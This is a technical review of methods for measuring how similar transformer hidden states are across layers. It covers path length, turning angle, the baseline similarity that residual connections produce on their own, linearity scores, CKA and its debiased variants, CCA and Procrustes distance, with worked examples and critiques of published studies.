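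### Path length and turning angle

Measures of the whole depth trajectory treat the successive states as points on a path. Pandey and colleagues define its length as the sum of the lengths of all the updates:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert$$

Path length ignores the direction of each change, so adding a vector and then removing it counts the vector's length twice. It also depends on the scale of the states, so if every state were ten times longer, the path would be ten times longer too. One massive activation that appears and later disappears can account for most of the total.

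Dividing the path length by the straight-line distance between the first and last states removes the dependence on scale. This length-to-chord ratio is 1 for a straight path and higher for one that bends or doubles back.

The turning angle measures bending at a single point, as the angle between successive updates:

$$\kappa_l = \arccos\left(\frac{u_{l-1} \cdot u_l}{\lVert u_{l-1} \rVert \, \lVert u_l \rVert}\right)$$

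It ignores the updates' lengths and how the updates relate to the state. It differs from both the angle between neighboring states and the update angle φ, as the three thirty-layer examples show. The starting state has length 1 in all three examples.

| Path | Cosine of neighboring states | Turning angle | Path length | Length-to-chord ratio | Cosine of first and last states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
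| A new direction at every layer | 0.958 | 90° | 18.0 | 5.1 | 0.27 |
| Adding and removing one vector | 0.958 | 180° | 9.0 | Undefined, since the path ends where it began | 1 |
| Constant rotation in one plane | 0.958 | 17° | 18.0 | 4.0 | −0.78 |

The rotating path is the smoothest of the three when measured by turning angle, but its last state is the least similar to its first. The path that reverses at every layer ends in the same state it started in. Anyone who describes a trajectory as smooth therefore has to say which measure they used.

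*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) found that, within one text, a language model's hidden-state trajectories were straighter at the ends of sentences, and that larger updates followed.

The turning angle between two unrelated updates should be about 90 degrees, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. Patrawala and colleagues show that the cosine between two random vectors averages 0 and has a variance of $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/64, which corresponds to an angle of about 0.9 degrees. Angles clearly below 90 degrees mean that a layer partly continues the previous update, and angles clearly above 90 degrees mean that it partly undoes that update.

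Layers often partly undo the update made by the layer before. Patrawala and colleagues averaged over about 100,000 tokens and found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, adjacent updates had an average cosine of about −0.2 (a turning angle of about 102 degrees). For some pairs of layers, the average was as low as −0.4 (114 degrees). Updates from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or positively aligned. If two successive updates are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later one removes a fifth of the earlier one, compared with all of it in the path that adds and removes one vector.

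Real layers may favor certain directions, so 90 degrees isn't always the right angle to expect between unrelated updates. Patrawala and colleagues therefore made a second comparison, with updates drawn independently from each layer's actual outputs. The typical opposing pair was still about three standard deviations from what this comparison predicted. When they scaled up the earlier layer's update before passing it on, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. The later layer therefore responds to what the earlier one wrote, and a high cosine between neighboring states would not reveal this dependence. It could be part of structured processing. The researchers suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this explanation directly.

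Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, compared the real paths of token vectors through the layers with artificial paths that had the same step lengths but random directions. They followed one word from each of 100 sentences through BERT and related encoder models. For the 12-layer BERT, the ratio of path length to the straight-line distance between its endpoints averaged 3.42 for the random paths, close to the square root of 12, as expected for twelve unrelated steps of similar length. The real paths averaged 5.29, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the representation space is curved.

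Normalization is a simpler explanation that may account for part of the gap. BERT normalizes the state after each sublayer's addition, which keeps states at similar lengths, while the random paths had no such constraint. A path that can't move outward tends to cover less net distance in the same number of steps. A better comparison would apply the same normalization to the random paths.

Their results for the 24-layer BERT also show the limits of the turning angle, which compares only neighboring updates. Of 2,300 turning angles, 527 were below 80 degrees and only 106 were above 100 degrees, so neighboring updates reinforced each other more often than they canceled. The paths were nevertheless less direct than the random paths, with a length-to-chord ratio of 10.07 against 4.72. Much of the cancellation probably came from updates further apart.

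Pandey and colleagues define path length and turning angle in standard, usable ways, but their measurements shouldn't count as evidence until someone reproduces them. The caption of one figure, on how a model separates the meanings of ambiguous words, gives a 6.5-fold separation "in mock data". The main text gives 5.6-fold for what appears to be the same result in GPT-2, but the distances listed there, 0.11 and 0.67, imply about 6.1-fold. Placeholder data may have affected only that figure, but readers can't tell from the paper.

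Pandey and colleagues also report surprisingly small turning angles, with averages between 15 and 48 degrees. Unrelated updates would give 90 degrees, and Patrawala and colleagues found angles above 90 degrees in most of the families they tested. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Pandey and colleagues average a prompt's tokens before measuring, which may straighten the path. Running their public code on newly recorded states, both with averaging and token by token, would show whether this explains the difference.

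## Working out how much similarity comes from the architecture

A cosine similarity of 0.98 between neighboring layers is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline similarity, which is what the architecture alone would produce if the network had learned nothing. For a plain residual stream, this baseline is high and rises with depth.

### Adding unrelated updates

Suppose the embedding has length 1, and every layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, analyze this case to decide how large each layer's update should be at the start of training. The squared length of the state grows by 1 with every update, so the state has length $\sqrt{l}$ just before update number $l$. The relative update size is then $1/\sqrt{l}$, and the formula for the cosine reduces to

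$$\cos(h_{l-1}, h_l) = \sqrt{\frac{l}{l+1}}$$

| Update number | Relative update size | Cosine of neighboring states | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 79 | 0.11 | 0.994 | 0.04 |

Stability can therefore rise with depth without any reasoning, or even any training. *ShortGPT* (2024) derives the same leading term for randomly initialized models in an appendix on why the layers of pre-norm models are so similar.

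The right-angle assumption fits at least some trained models. In the OPT family, *Deja Vu* found a cosine close to 0 between a sublayer's input and its output. Early in training, though, updates often point partly in the same direction as the state, and Figliolia and Millidge note that the state's length can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. If every update had a cosine of 0.5 with the state it is added to, the thirtieth pair of neighboring states would have a cosine of about 0.999, compared with 0.984 for updates at right angles.

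The length of the embedding matters mainly in the first few layers. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) fed GPT-2 random tokens and found that the average state grew almost elevenfold between the embedding and the next recorded layer. If the update that caused this growth were at right angles to the embedding, the cosine similarity between the two states would be 0.09, and the paper reports a value close to 0. A residual connection always copies the state, but the copy is the larger part of the result only if the update is shorter than the state.

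Unrelated updates alone can meet some published thresholds for layers that do little. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* uses a 95 percent similarity threshold for idle layers. Unrelated updates pass it at the tenth update and reach 98 percent by the twenty-third, where one model's idle layers begin. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites angular distances below 0.2 in the deeper layers of DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B as evidence that those layers do little. With unrelated updates, the angular distance between neighboring states is below 0.2 from the second update onward.

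*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that larger models have more similar layers. The baseline may also explain this result, because larger models usually have more layers and the baseline rises with depth. Averaged over all neighboring pairs, the baseline cosine is 0.85 for a network with 6 updates and 0.95 for one with 32.

### Why later layers rarely catch up

Each sublayer in a pre-norm model receives a normalized copy of the state. Csordás and colleagues explain that its output at initialization therefore has about the same expected length at every depth, while the state it is added to keeps getting longer. For a late layer to change the state's direction as much as an early one does, its output would have to grow in proportion to the state.

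Training could achieve this by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most training recipes include weight decay, which discourages such growth by shrinking the weights slightly at every step. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests that models compensate through the learned scales in the normalization before each sublayer, which can amplify the sublayer's input.

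The compensation seems partial. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that sublayer outputs grew with depth, but more slowly than the residual stream. The relative update size stayed fairly level through the first half of the network and then dropped, whereas under the baseline it would fall from the start. So training changes the profile, although updates in the second half still end up small.

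Figliolia and Millidge describe a further obstacle. Normalization removes the length of each token's state from the sublayer's input. Suppose two tokens have states that point the same way, with lengths 10 and 40. Apart from what attention brings in, the layer computes the same update for both. If that update has length 4 and is at right angles to the states, the cosine similarity between the state before and after the update is 0.93 for the shorter state and 0.995 for the longer one. So tokens with longer states tend to look more stable, whatever the layer computes.

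Sun, Song and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the variance of the states grows exponentially with depth and that very deep layers therefore nearly copy their input. Their mathematics doesn't establish this. In their lemma, each layer multiplies the variance by roughly $1 + 1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the current standard deviation. That factor approaches 1 as $\sigma$ grows, so the variance grows with about the square of depth. Exponential growth would also require updates that grow in proportion to the state. If those updates were at right angles to the state, the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output would stay constant instead of rising with depth.

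### Four controls

No trained model adds equal and unrelated updates, so a good baseline has to use measurements from the model itself. Four controls do this in different ways.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained copy of the model | The connections, the normalization and the initialization | Everything the model learned |
| Random updates of matched length | The length of each trained update | The learned directions |
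| Updates shuffled across layers | A token's actual updates, and its first and last states | The order of the updates |
| Comparing updates instead of states | What each layer added | The copied state |

The untrained copy needs the same initialization as the original model because some recipes give deeper networks smaller starting weights in the parts that write to the residual stream, which raises the baseline similarity between layers. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that random weights alone can push the last-token states of different texts to an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Centering the states of both models keeps the component these states share from dominating the comparison.

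The matched-length control replaces each real update with a random vector of the same length. This vector is almost at right angles to the state, so the expected cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. For small updates that is close to the lowest possible value, so a real layer's cosine can be noticeably higher than the control's but hardly lower. The control is more useful over several layers, where real updates, unlike random ones, may reinforce or cancel each other.

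Random directions may also be too easy a comparison, because a real layer's updates point in some directions more than others. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem in measuring how much of a model's knowledge simple word associations can explain. One of its controls removes a random part of the states that has the same variance as the part under study. Another repeats the real procedure with vectors assigned to the wrong items. A similar control for layer-to-layer change would give each token the update that the same layer computed for another token. This would preserve the layer's common update directions and remove only the match between each update and its token.

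Shuffling a token's recorded updates changes neither its final state nor its path length, because both are sums, which don't depend on order. If similarity still rises with depth along the shuffled path, the original order of the updates can't be the reason. The layers aren't rerun in the shuffled order, since that would produce different updates. Shuffling works poorly for tokens with massive activations, because the shuffled path may subtract a huge value before adding it.

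Comparing updates removes the copied state from the score, and unrelated updates should have a cosine near 0. The residual connection still has some influence, because neighboring layers receive almost the same input and may therefore produce similar updates.

### What remains of near-perfect linearity

The best-known case of a high score that depends on the copied state concerns linearity. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a single linear map could predict the states at one layer from those at the layer before. With $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ for the two sets of states, centered and scaled to the same overall size, their score is

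$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y} \rVert^2$$

"Your Transformer is Secretly Linear" reports a linearity score of about 0.99 between the representations at consecutive layers in models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. The score was significantly lower when each layer's input was subtracted from its output.

They attribute the high score partly to the small size of the updates, but that may be enough to explain all of it. Suppose that no linear map can predict anything about the updates, and that the updates are a tenth as long as the states. A linear map that copies its input then misses only the update, and the score is $1/(1 + 0.1^2)$, or about 0.99. So a layer could look almost perfectly linear even if its update were entirely nonlinear.

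Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that, in every model with public training checkpoints, the linearity of the full states was high early in pretraining and declined on average as training continued. This is what we would expect if the linearity score mostly reflects copying.

Later measurements without the residual path vary widely. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted the best linear map from each MLP's input to its output in three small models. In GPT-2, the map explained 99.6 percent of the output's variance in the third layer and 22 percent in the ninth. Architecture alone doesn't determine how linear each layer is, because Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function as GPT-2 but a very different pattern across layers. In the second layer, the map explained 95 percent of the variance for GPT-2 and 45 percent for Pythia. Replacing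 that MLP with the linear map raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia. The variance figures can overstate how linear a layer is, since a few coordinates with very large variance may account for most of the fit. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), which applies the linearity score to models that process both images and text, also includes a version that leaves out the residuals.

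A linear fit may also hold only for the states it was fitted to. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) replaced layers of Mistral 7B with linear maps. Replacing the last layer alone raised perplexity by 1.71. After five replacements in a row, the explained variance fell from 94 to 60 percent and perplexity rose by 151, because each replacement changed the states that the following layers received.

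### Cosine, CKA and straight paths

Residual connections also affect how different similarity measures relate to each other. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) trained DeiT-S, a 12-layer Transformer that classifies images, on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). They compared each layer with the final layer using CKA and the cosine similarity of centered states, and the two scores followed the same trend across layers.

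The measures could have disagreed, because CKA ignores rotation. If a layer rotated every state by 90 degrees in the same way, CKA would stay at 1 while the cosine fell to 0. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the layers hardly rotate the states as a group, and they attribute this to the residual connections. To check this, they trained 9-layer networks made only of MLP layers to recognize handwritten digits. CKA agreed with the cosine and with the accuracy obtained by applying the output layer to intermediate states in the networks with residual connections, but not in those without them.

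The depth profile also depended on the task. On CIFAR-10 the later layers formed a plateau of high similarity, while on ImageNet similarity fell quickly as layers got further apart. Both models had the same architecture, so the baseline can't explain the difference. The harder task may have required useful computation in more layers, although the datasets also differ in size.

To explain why layers become more similar to the last one as they get closer to it, Jiang and colleagues assume that training with weight decay moves the representations along a geodesic, the shortest path from the first layer to the last. For a single input, this amounts to equal steps along a straight line through $L$ layers:

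$$h_l = \left(1 - \frac{l}{L}\right)h_0 + \frac{l}{L}\,h_L$$

Their theorem states that for any layers $i < j < k$, the cosine between $h_i$ and $h_k$ is smaller than the cosine between $h_j$ and $h_k$. The published proof assumes that the first and last states have length 1, and it has an error in one derivative. The result still holds, because when a point moves in a straight line toward a target, the angle between their vectors shrinks steadily.

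The theorem therefore depends on the assumption, which language models don't appear to satisfy. On a straight path with equal steps, all updates are identical, so neighboring updates have a cosine of 1. Patrawala and colleagues measured about −0.2 in most of the language models they tested. The theorem's conclusion can also hold without a straight path. If the updates are unrelated and equal in length, the cosine between the states after $j$ and $k$ updates is $\sqrt{(j+1)/(k+1)}$, which also rises as $j$ approaches $k$. In a network with 12 updates, the cosine with the last state would be 0.28 for the embedding, 0.73 after six updates and 0.96 after eleven. Without an untrained DeiT-S for comparison, we can't tell whether the rise that Jiang and colleagues observed comes from a learned path or from the baseline.

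They also propose a way to raise similarity through the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Their aligned training applies the model's one output layer to the state at every layer and adds up the prediction errors, giving layer $l$ a weight of $2l/(L(L+1))$ so that later layers count more. This pushes every layer's state toward the form that the output layer can read, and so toward the last state. On CIFAR-10, the number of layers the model needed for nearly full training accuracy fell from 12 to about 7. Later layers became more stable because little was left for them to do, which is hard to reconcile with treating stability as a sign of extended processing. (It also led to more saturation events, in which the top prediction settles before the last layer.)

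On ImageNet, the aligned model reached 77.96 percent accuracy and ran 1.36 times as fast when it could stop early on images it was confident about. The standard model reached 80.28 percent. Adding a term that directly rewarded high cosine similarity had little effect on similarity or the accuracy of earlier layers.

Razzhigaev and colleagues had more success when they pretrained small language models with a loss term that directly rewarded similarity between neighboring layers. The term raised a 650-million-parameter model's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, from 43.3 to 46.1. Unexpectedly, it also made the layers less linear. The researchers hypothesize that the model compensates for more similar states with more nonlinear processing.

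### Changing the design changes the score

The clearest evidence that architecture shapes the profile comes from changing where the model normalizes. A post-norm model, such as BERT, normalizes the state itself after each addition. Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, trained two 130-million-parameter LLaMA models that were identical except that one was pre-norm and the other post-norm. Neighboring layers became more similar with depth in the pre-norm model and less similar with depth in the post-norm model.

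At that size the two designs predicted text almost equally well, with perplexities of 26.78 for pre-norm and 26.95 for post-norm, so models with opposite stability profiles can perform about the same. The profiles differ partly because post-norm keeps resetting the state's length, so equal updates would give a flat profile instead of a rising one. Li and colleagues also found that very little of the training signal reached the early post-norm layers, which may be similar to each other because they learned little.

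Sun, Song and colleagues keep pre-norm but multiply the normalized input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$, a method they call LayerNorm Scaling. It slowed the growth of the residual stream and improved language modeling in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. They credit the improvement to deeper layers contributing more.

At initialization, however, LayerNorm Scaling should make late layers look more stable. If scaling the input by $1/\sqrt{l}$ shrinks each update by the same factor, the thirtieth update has a baseline cosine of 0.997, compared with 0.984 without scaling. Scaling also slows the growth of the residual stream, but it shrinks the late updates even more. Training could reverse this, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no discernible improvement in how models used depth on three diagnostics, and the method seemed to concentrate computation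 in earlier layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared designs with up to 512 layers and found that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain pre-norm models kept improving up to 256.

Figliolia and Millidge change the relative update size directly. Their design removes the part of each update that points along the state, then scales the rest in proportion to the state's length. They trained models with 18 to 40 layers and added up the angles by which each layer turned the state. The total grew roughly in proportion to depth in their design and more slowly in ordinary models. The baseline predicts this slower growth, because the total angle from unrelated updates grows with the square root of depth. The new design also had a lower training loss at every depth, so less stability in late layers was associated with better prediction.

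Other designs change what counts as the hidden state. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams. Each layer reads its input from these streams and writes its output back to all of them. Mixing the streams can lower the similarity within each one even if the layer adds nothing. For example, averaging two streams that hold (1, 0) and (0, 1) turns both into (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each earlier value. When the columns of the mixing matrix sum to one, as in DeepSeek-V4, mixing doesn't change the sum of the streams, so that sum is the closest equivalent of an ordinary residual stream.

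*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that Kimi developed Attention Residuals in response to dilution, its term for the shrinking share of each layer in a growing sum. In the version Luo and colleagues describe, each layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and earlier outputs. The learned vectors that determine the weights start at zero, so all weights are equal at first. An equal average points in the same direction as a plain sum, so an untrained copy has the usual baseline. After training, one layer might draw mostly on the third output and the next mostly on the ninth. Their inputs could then have a cosine near 0 even if what the layers compute does not change abruptly.

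The cleanest comparison would be with a Transformer that has no residual connections. *Cutting the Skip* (Ji, Martens and colleagues, 2026) describes an initialization that makes it possible to train image Transformers without them, and these models outperformed strong residual models on tasks that require a prediction for each part of an image. No layer in such a network automatically copies its input, so high similarity between layers would have to come from training or from the initialization. Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy would separate the two.

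### When two models' scores can be compared

The safest comparison uses the same model on two sets of inputs, because the architecture and weights are then identical. Comparing checkpoints from one training run is nearly as safe. The checkpoints share an architecture, but their update lengths may differ, so the comparison should include the matched-length control.

Researchers can meaningfully compare cosines from two separately trained models only if the models have the same kind of residual path, normalization placement and number of layers, and if the states are recorded in the same way. The activation function may matter too. *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* followed six models through training and found that the main MLP directions of neighboring layers initially aligned in all of them. The alignment lasted in Pythia and BLOOM, which use the GELU activation function, and faded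 in OLMo-2 and TinyLlama, which use SwiGLU. The model families also differ in other ways, so the activation function may not be the cause.

Models with different designs each need their own baseline. Matching layers by relative position, such as halfway through the network, doesn't remove this need, because the baseline depends on how many updates came before. Suppose two models both have a cosine of 0.98, a turn of 11.5 degrees, one at its tenth update and the other at its thirtieth. Unrelated updates of equal length would turn the state by 17.5 degrees at the tenth update and 10.3 degrees at the thirtieth. The first model's state therefore turns about a third less than its baseline, and the second's about a tenth more.

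## Comparing how two layers arrange many inputs

The cosine compares one input's vector before and after a layer, so it doesn't show whether the layer has changed how inputs relate to each other. Suppose a model reads a hundred arithmetic problems that each require an intermediate result. A layer that computes this result may move the states of problems with the same result closer together. To see this, a researcher has to compare the arrangement of all hundred states before and after the layer. Comparing arrangements also works for separately trained networks, whose layers may differ in width and don't share coordinates.

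### Building CKA from pairs of inputs

The usual score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing neural networks. CKA uses the hidden states of the same $n$ inputs at two layers, with one state per input at each layer. The states from one layer form the rows of a matrix $X$, and those from the other form the rows of $Y$.

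1. Subtract the layer's average state from every row.
2. Take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives each layer an $n \times n$ table, $K = XX^\top$ for the first layer and $L = YY^\top$ for the second.
3. Treat each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine between the two lists.

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

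Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This version is linear CKA. Other versions replace the dot product with a different similarity function, or "kernel". The RBF kernel, for example, can give more weight to pairs of inputs that lie close together. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

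CKA stays the same if a layer adds one fixed vector to every state, rotates or reflects all the states together, or multiplies them all by one number. It changes if a layer stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should have these properties because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, while the relative size of different directions affects how a network trains.

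Their argument is strongest for separately trained networks. Within one model, the layers share a residual stream, and a later layer may read an early result from a fixed direction. If a layer in between applied the same rotation to every state, the result would no longer lie along that direction, but CKA between the states before and after the rotation would still be 1.

Four points at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) show how CKA and the cosine differ. Rotating them by 90 degrees puts every point at right angles to its old position, so the average cosine is 0. The rotation doesn't change the distances between the points, so CKA is 1.

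Now stretch the first axis threefold instead, which moves the first two points to (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Every point keeps its direction, so the average cosine is 1. In the table of dot products, the four entries for the first pair of points grow from ±1 to ±9, while those for the second pair stay at ±1. CKA is therefore

$$\frac{4\cdot 9 + 4\cdot 1}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{4\cdot 81 + 4\cdot 1}} = \frac{40}{51.2} = 0.78$$

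So either measure can show perfect similarity when the other doesn't. The two measures usually agree more closely in trained Transformers, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to residual connections.

### CCA, Procrustes distance and shared neighbors

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of coordinates at each of the two layers so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. Two variants reduce the influence of noise. SVCCA first drops directions with little variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of a layer's output.

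Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two sets of states remain after the best possible rotation of one onto the other. If both sets are centered and scaled so that $\lVert X\rVert_F = \lVert Y\rVert_F = 1$, its square is

$$\min_R \lVert X - YR\rVert_F^2 = 2 - 2\,\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

where $R$ is a rotation or reflection and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. That sum can itself serve as a similarity score from 0 to 1.

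Neighbor overlap is the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbors that are the same at both layers. Changes in distance affect it only if they change which inputs are among those neighbors.

| Measure | All points rotated by 90° | First axis stretched threefold |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0 | 1 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes similarity | 1 | 0.89 |
| Overlap of two nearest neighbors | 1 | 0.75 |

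(With only three other points to choose from, the expected neighbor overlap for unrelated arrangements is already 0.67.)

CCA gives the stretch a perfect score because it ignores any invertible linear map, meaning any linear change that another linear map could undo. Kornblith and colleagues show how this relates to CKA by breaking each layer into principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which its states vary. If $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the variances of the two layers' components, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the components' normalized values across the inputs, then

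$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

The squared form of CCA uses the same sum but weights every component equally. A component with a thousandth of the largest one's variance counts equally in CCA but has almost no effect in CKA.

A similarity score that stays the same under every invertible linear map is useless when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Suppose a researcher records the states for 100 prompts in 4,096 dimensions. Unless those states are linearly dependent, some invertible map turns them into any other 100 independent states of that width, so the score is the same for every layer. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for all such scores.

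CCA needs many more inputs than dimensions. For unrelated random data, the average squared correlation is about $p/(n-1)$, where $p$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 8,192 inputs in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.5.

Kornblith and colleagues also tested whether each score could be used to match corresponding layers in ten convolutional image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Linear CKA was accurate 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 45.4 percent for linear regression and between 1.4 and 15.1 percent for the CCA scores. CKA's advantage was much smaller in Transformers, where every score did reasonably well and one form of CCA was among the best.

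The weighting that helps CKA match layers also makes it insensitive to small components that matter. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA hardly changed when low-variance components were removed, even when classifiers trained on the states became much less accurate. If the states have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and only the second carries an intermediate result, erasing that result still leaves a CKA of 0.99995 between the original and altered states.

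*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if linear CKA is high, a version of Procrustes similarity that allows rescaling must be high too. It also shows that two networks that compute the same function can have low raw CKA, because raw CKA depends on how strongly each network scales its features and how often it duplicates them.

### How an update changes CKA

The formula that links the cosine to a layer's update has a close counterpart for CKA. Let $X$ hold the centered states before a layer and $U$ the centered updates. The layer turns the table $K$ into

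$$(X+U)(X+U)^\top = K + D, \qquad D = XU^\top + UX^\top + UU^\top$$

CKA is the cosine between $K$ and $K + D$. The table $D$ therefore has the same role as the update in the earlier formula. If $q = \lVert D\rVert_F/\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the relative size of the change and $\psi$ is the angle between $D$ and $K$, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{1+q\cos\psi}{\sqrt{1+q^2+2q\cos\psi}} \qquad\text{and, for small } q,\qquad 1-\text{CKA} \approx \tfrac12\,q^2\sin^2\psi$$

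The same formula applies across several layers if $U$ holds the sum of their updates. When updates are small, the term $UU^\top$ contributes little, and most of the change comes from the dot products between one input's update and another input's state.

If states and updates are unrelated and both spread evenly over all dimensions, CKA for a large number of inputs is $1/(1+\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the relative update size. This is the square of the cosine between the old and new states when the update is at right angles to the old state. An update 30 percent as long as the state gives a cosine of 0.958 and a CKA of 0.917.

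But CKA can be far higher than the cosine if the states vary mainly along one direction. Suppose half the states are at +1 on one axis and half at −1, and a layer adds to each state an unrelated update of length 1, with the updates' directions spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between a state before and after the layer is 0.71. With enough inputs, CKA is 0.9996, because the original axis still has far more variance than any other direction.

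Researchers often display CKA for every pair of layers as a heatmap, in which a bright block marks a run of layers that all resemble each other. Copying from layer to layer produces some of this brightness. If the updates are unrelated and equal in size, the CKA between the states after $j$ and $k$ updates, for $j<k$, is $(j+1)/(k+1)$. The state after 9 updates then has a CKA above 0.9 with only the next state, but the state after 59 updates has one above 0.9 with each of the next six. The bright band along the diagonal therefore widens with depth even in a network that has learned nothing. This baseline doesn't explain a block with sharp edges.

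The choice of recording points can also create a pattern. When Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers of a 62-layer residual image network, the similarities formed a grid, because states recorded just after a residual addition resembled each other but activations recorded inside the blocks did not.

A bright block shows that the high-variance part of the arrangement stays roughly the same over those layers, but it doesn't show whether the layers contribute anything. Kornblith and colleagues made a convolutional network eight times deeper and found that more than half of its layers closely resembled the last one. To find out what those layers contributed, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's output. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which showed that the later layers of this network added little.

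### Why too few inputs give scores near 1

Standard CKA is biased upward when inputs are few. For unrelated random data of equal width, an approximation in Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, reduces to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p+n+1}$$

With 100 inputs in 4,096 dimensions, two layers with nothing in common would score about 0.98. The diagonal of each table contains every input's dot product with itself. In thousands of dimensions, these values are far larger than the dot products between unrelated inputs, so any two tables look alike. The score for unrelated data would drop to 0.1 only with about 37,000 inputs.

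The bias also hides real differences. If the score with unlimited inputs would be $s$, the score measured on $n$ inputs is about $(p+sn)/(p+n)$ for data spread evenly across $p$ dimensions. When a layer adds an unrelated update of the same length as the state, the true CKA is 0.5, but 100 inputs would give 0.99. With that many inputs, scores range only from 0.98 for unrelated representations to 1 for identical ones.

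Real states vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which reduces the problem. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) relates the chance level to a layer's effective dimension. One common definition is $D = (\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. $D$ equals the full width if all directions have equal variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. If a researcher shuffles the inputs at one layer to break their match with the other layer's, linear CKA averages exactly $\sqrt{D_X D_Y}/(n-1)$ over all shufflings, with both dimensions computed from the same $n$ inputs. For 100 inputs and an effective dimension of 20 at both layers, that is 0.20.

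Debiased CKA removes the diagonal. It sets $K_{ii}$ to zero and replaces ordinary centering with

$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}K_{il} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}K_{kj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}K_{kl} \qquad (i\neq j)$$

with $\tilde K_{ii}=0$. After the same steps for $L$, the score is the cosine between $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$. It can range from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 for unrelated data.

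Murphy and colleagues used standard and debiased CKA to compare brain scans of people looking at 720 images with an image network's responses to the same images. When they shuffled the scans so that scans and responses no longer matched by image, standard CKA fell only slightly, but debiased CKA fell to zero. With the correct matching, debiased CKA was positive but small.

A large sample also makes the score more stable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models stayed about the same across 500 random subsets of 10,000 images. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel varied somewhat more, even with 30,000 images.

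Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the inputs many times, take a high quantile $\tau$ of the resulting scores, rescale the observed score $s$ to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, and set negative values to zero. In the example above, a score of 0.988 with a chance level of 0.976 becomes 0.5, the true value.

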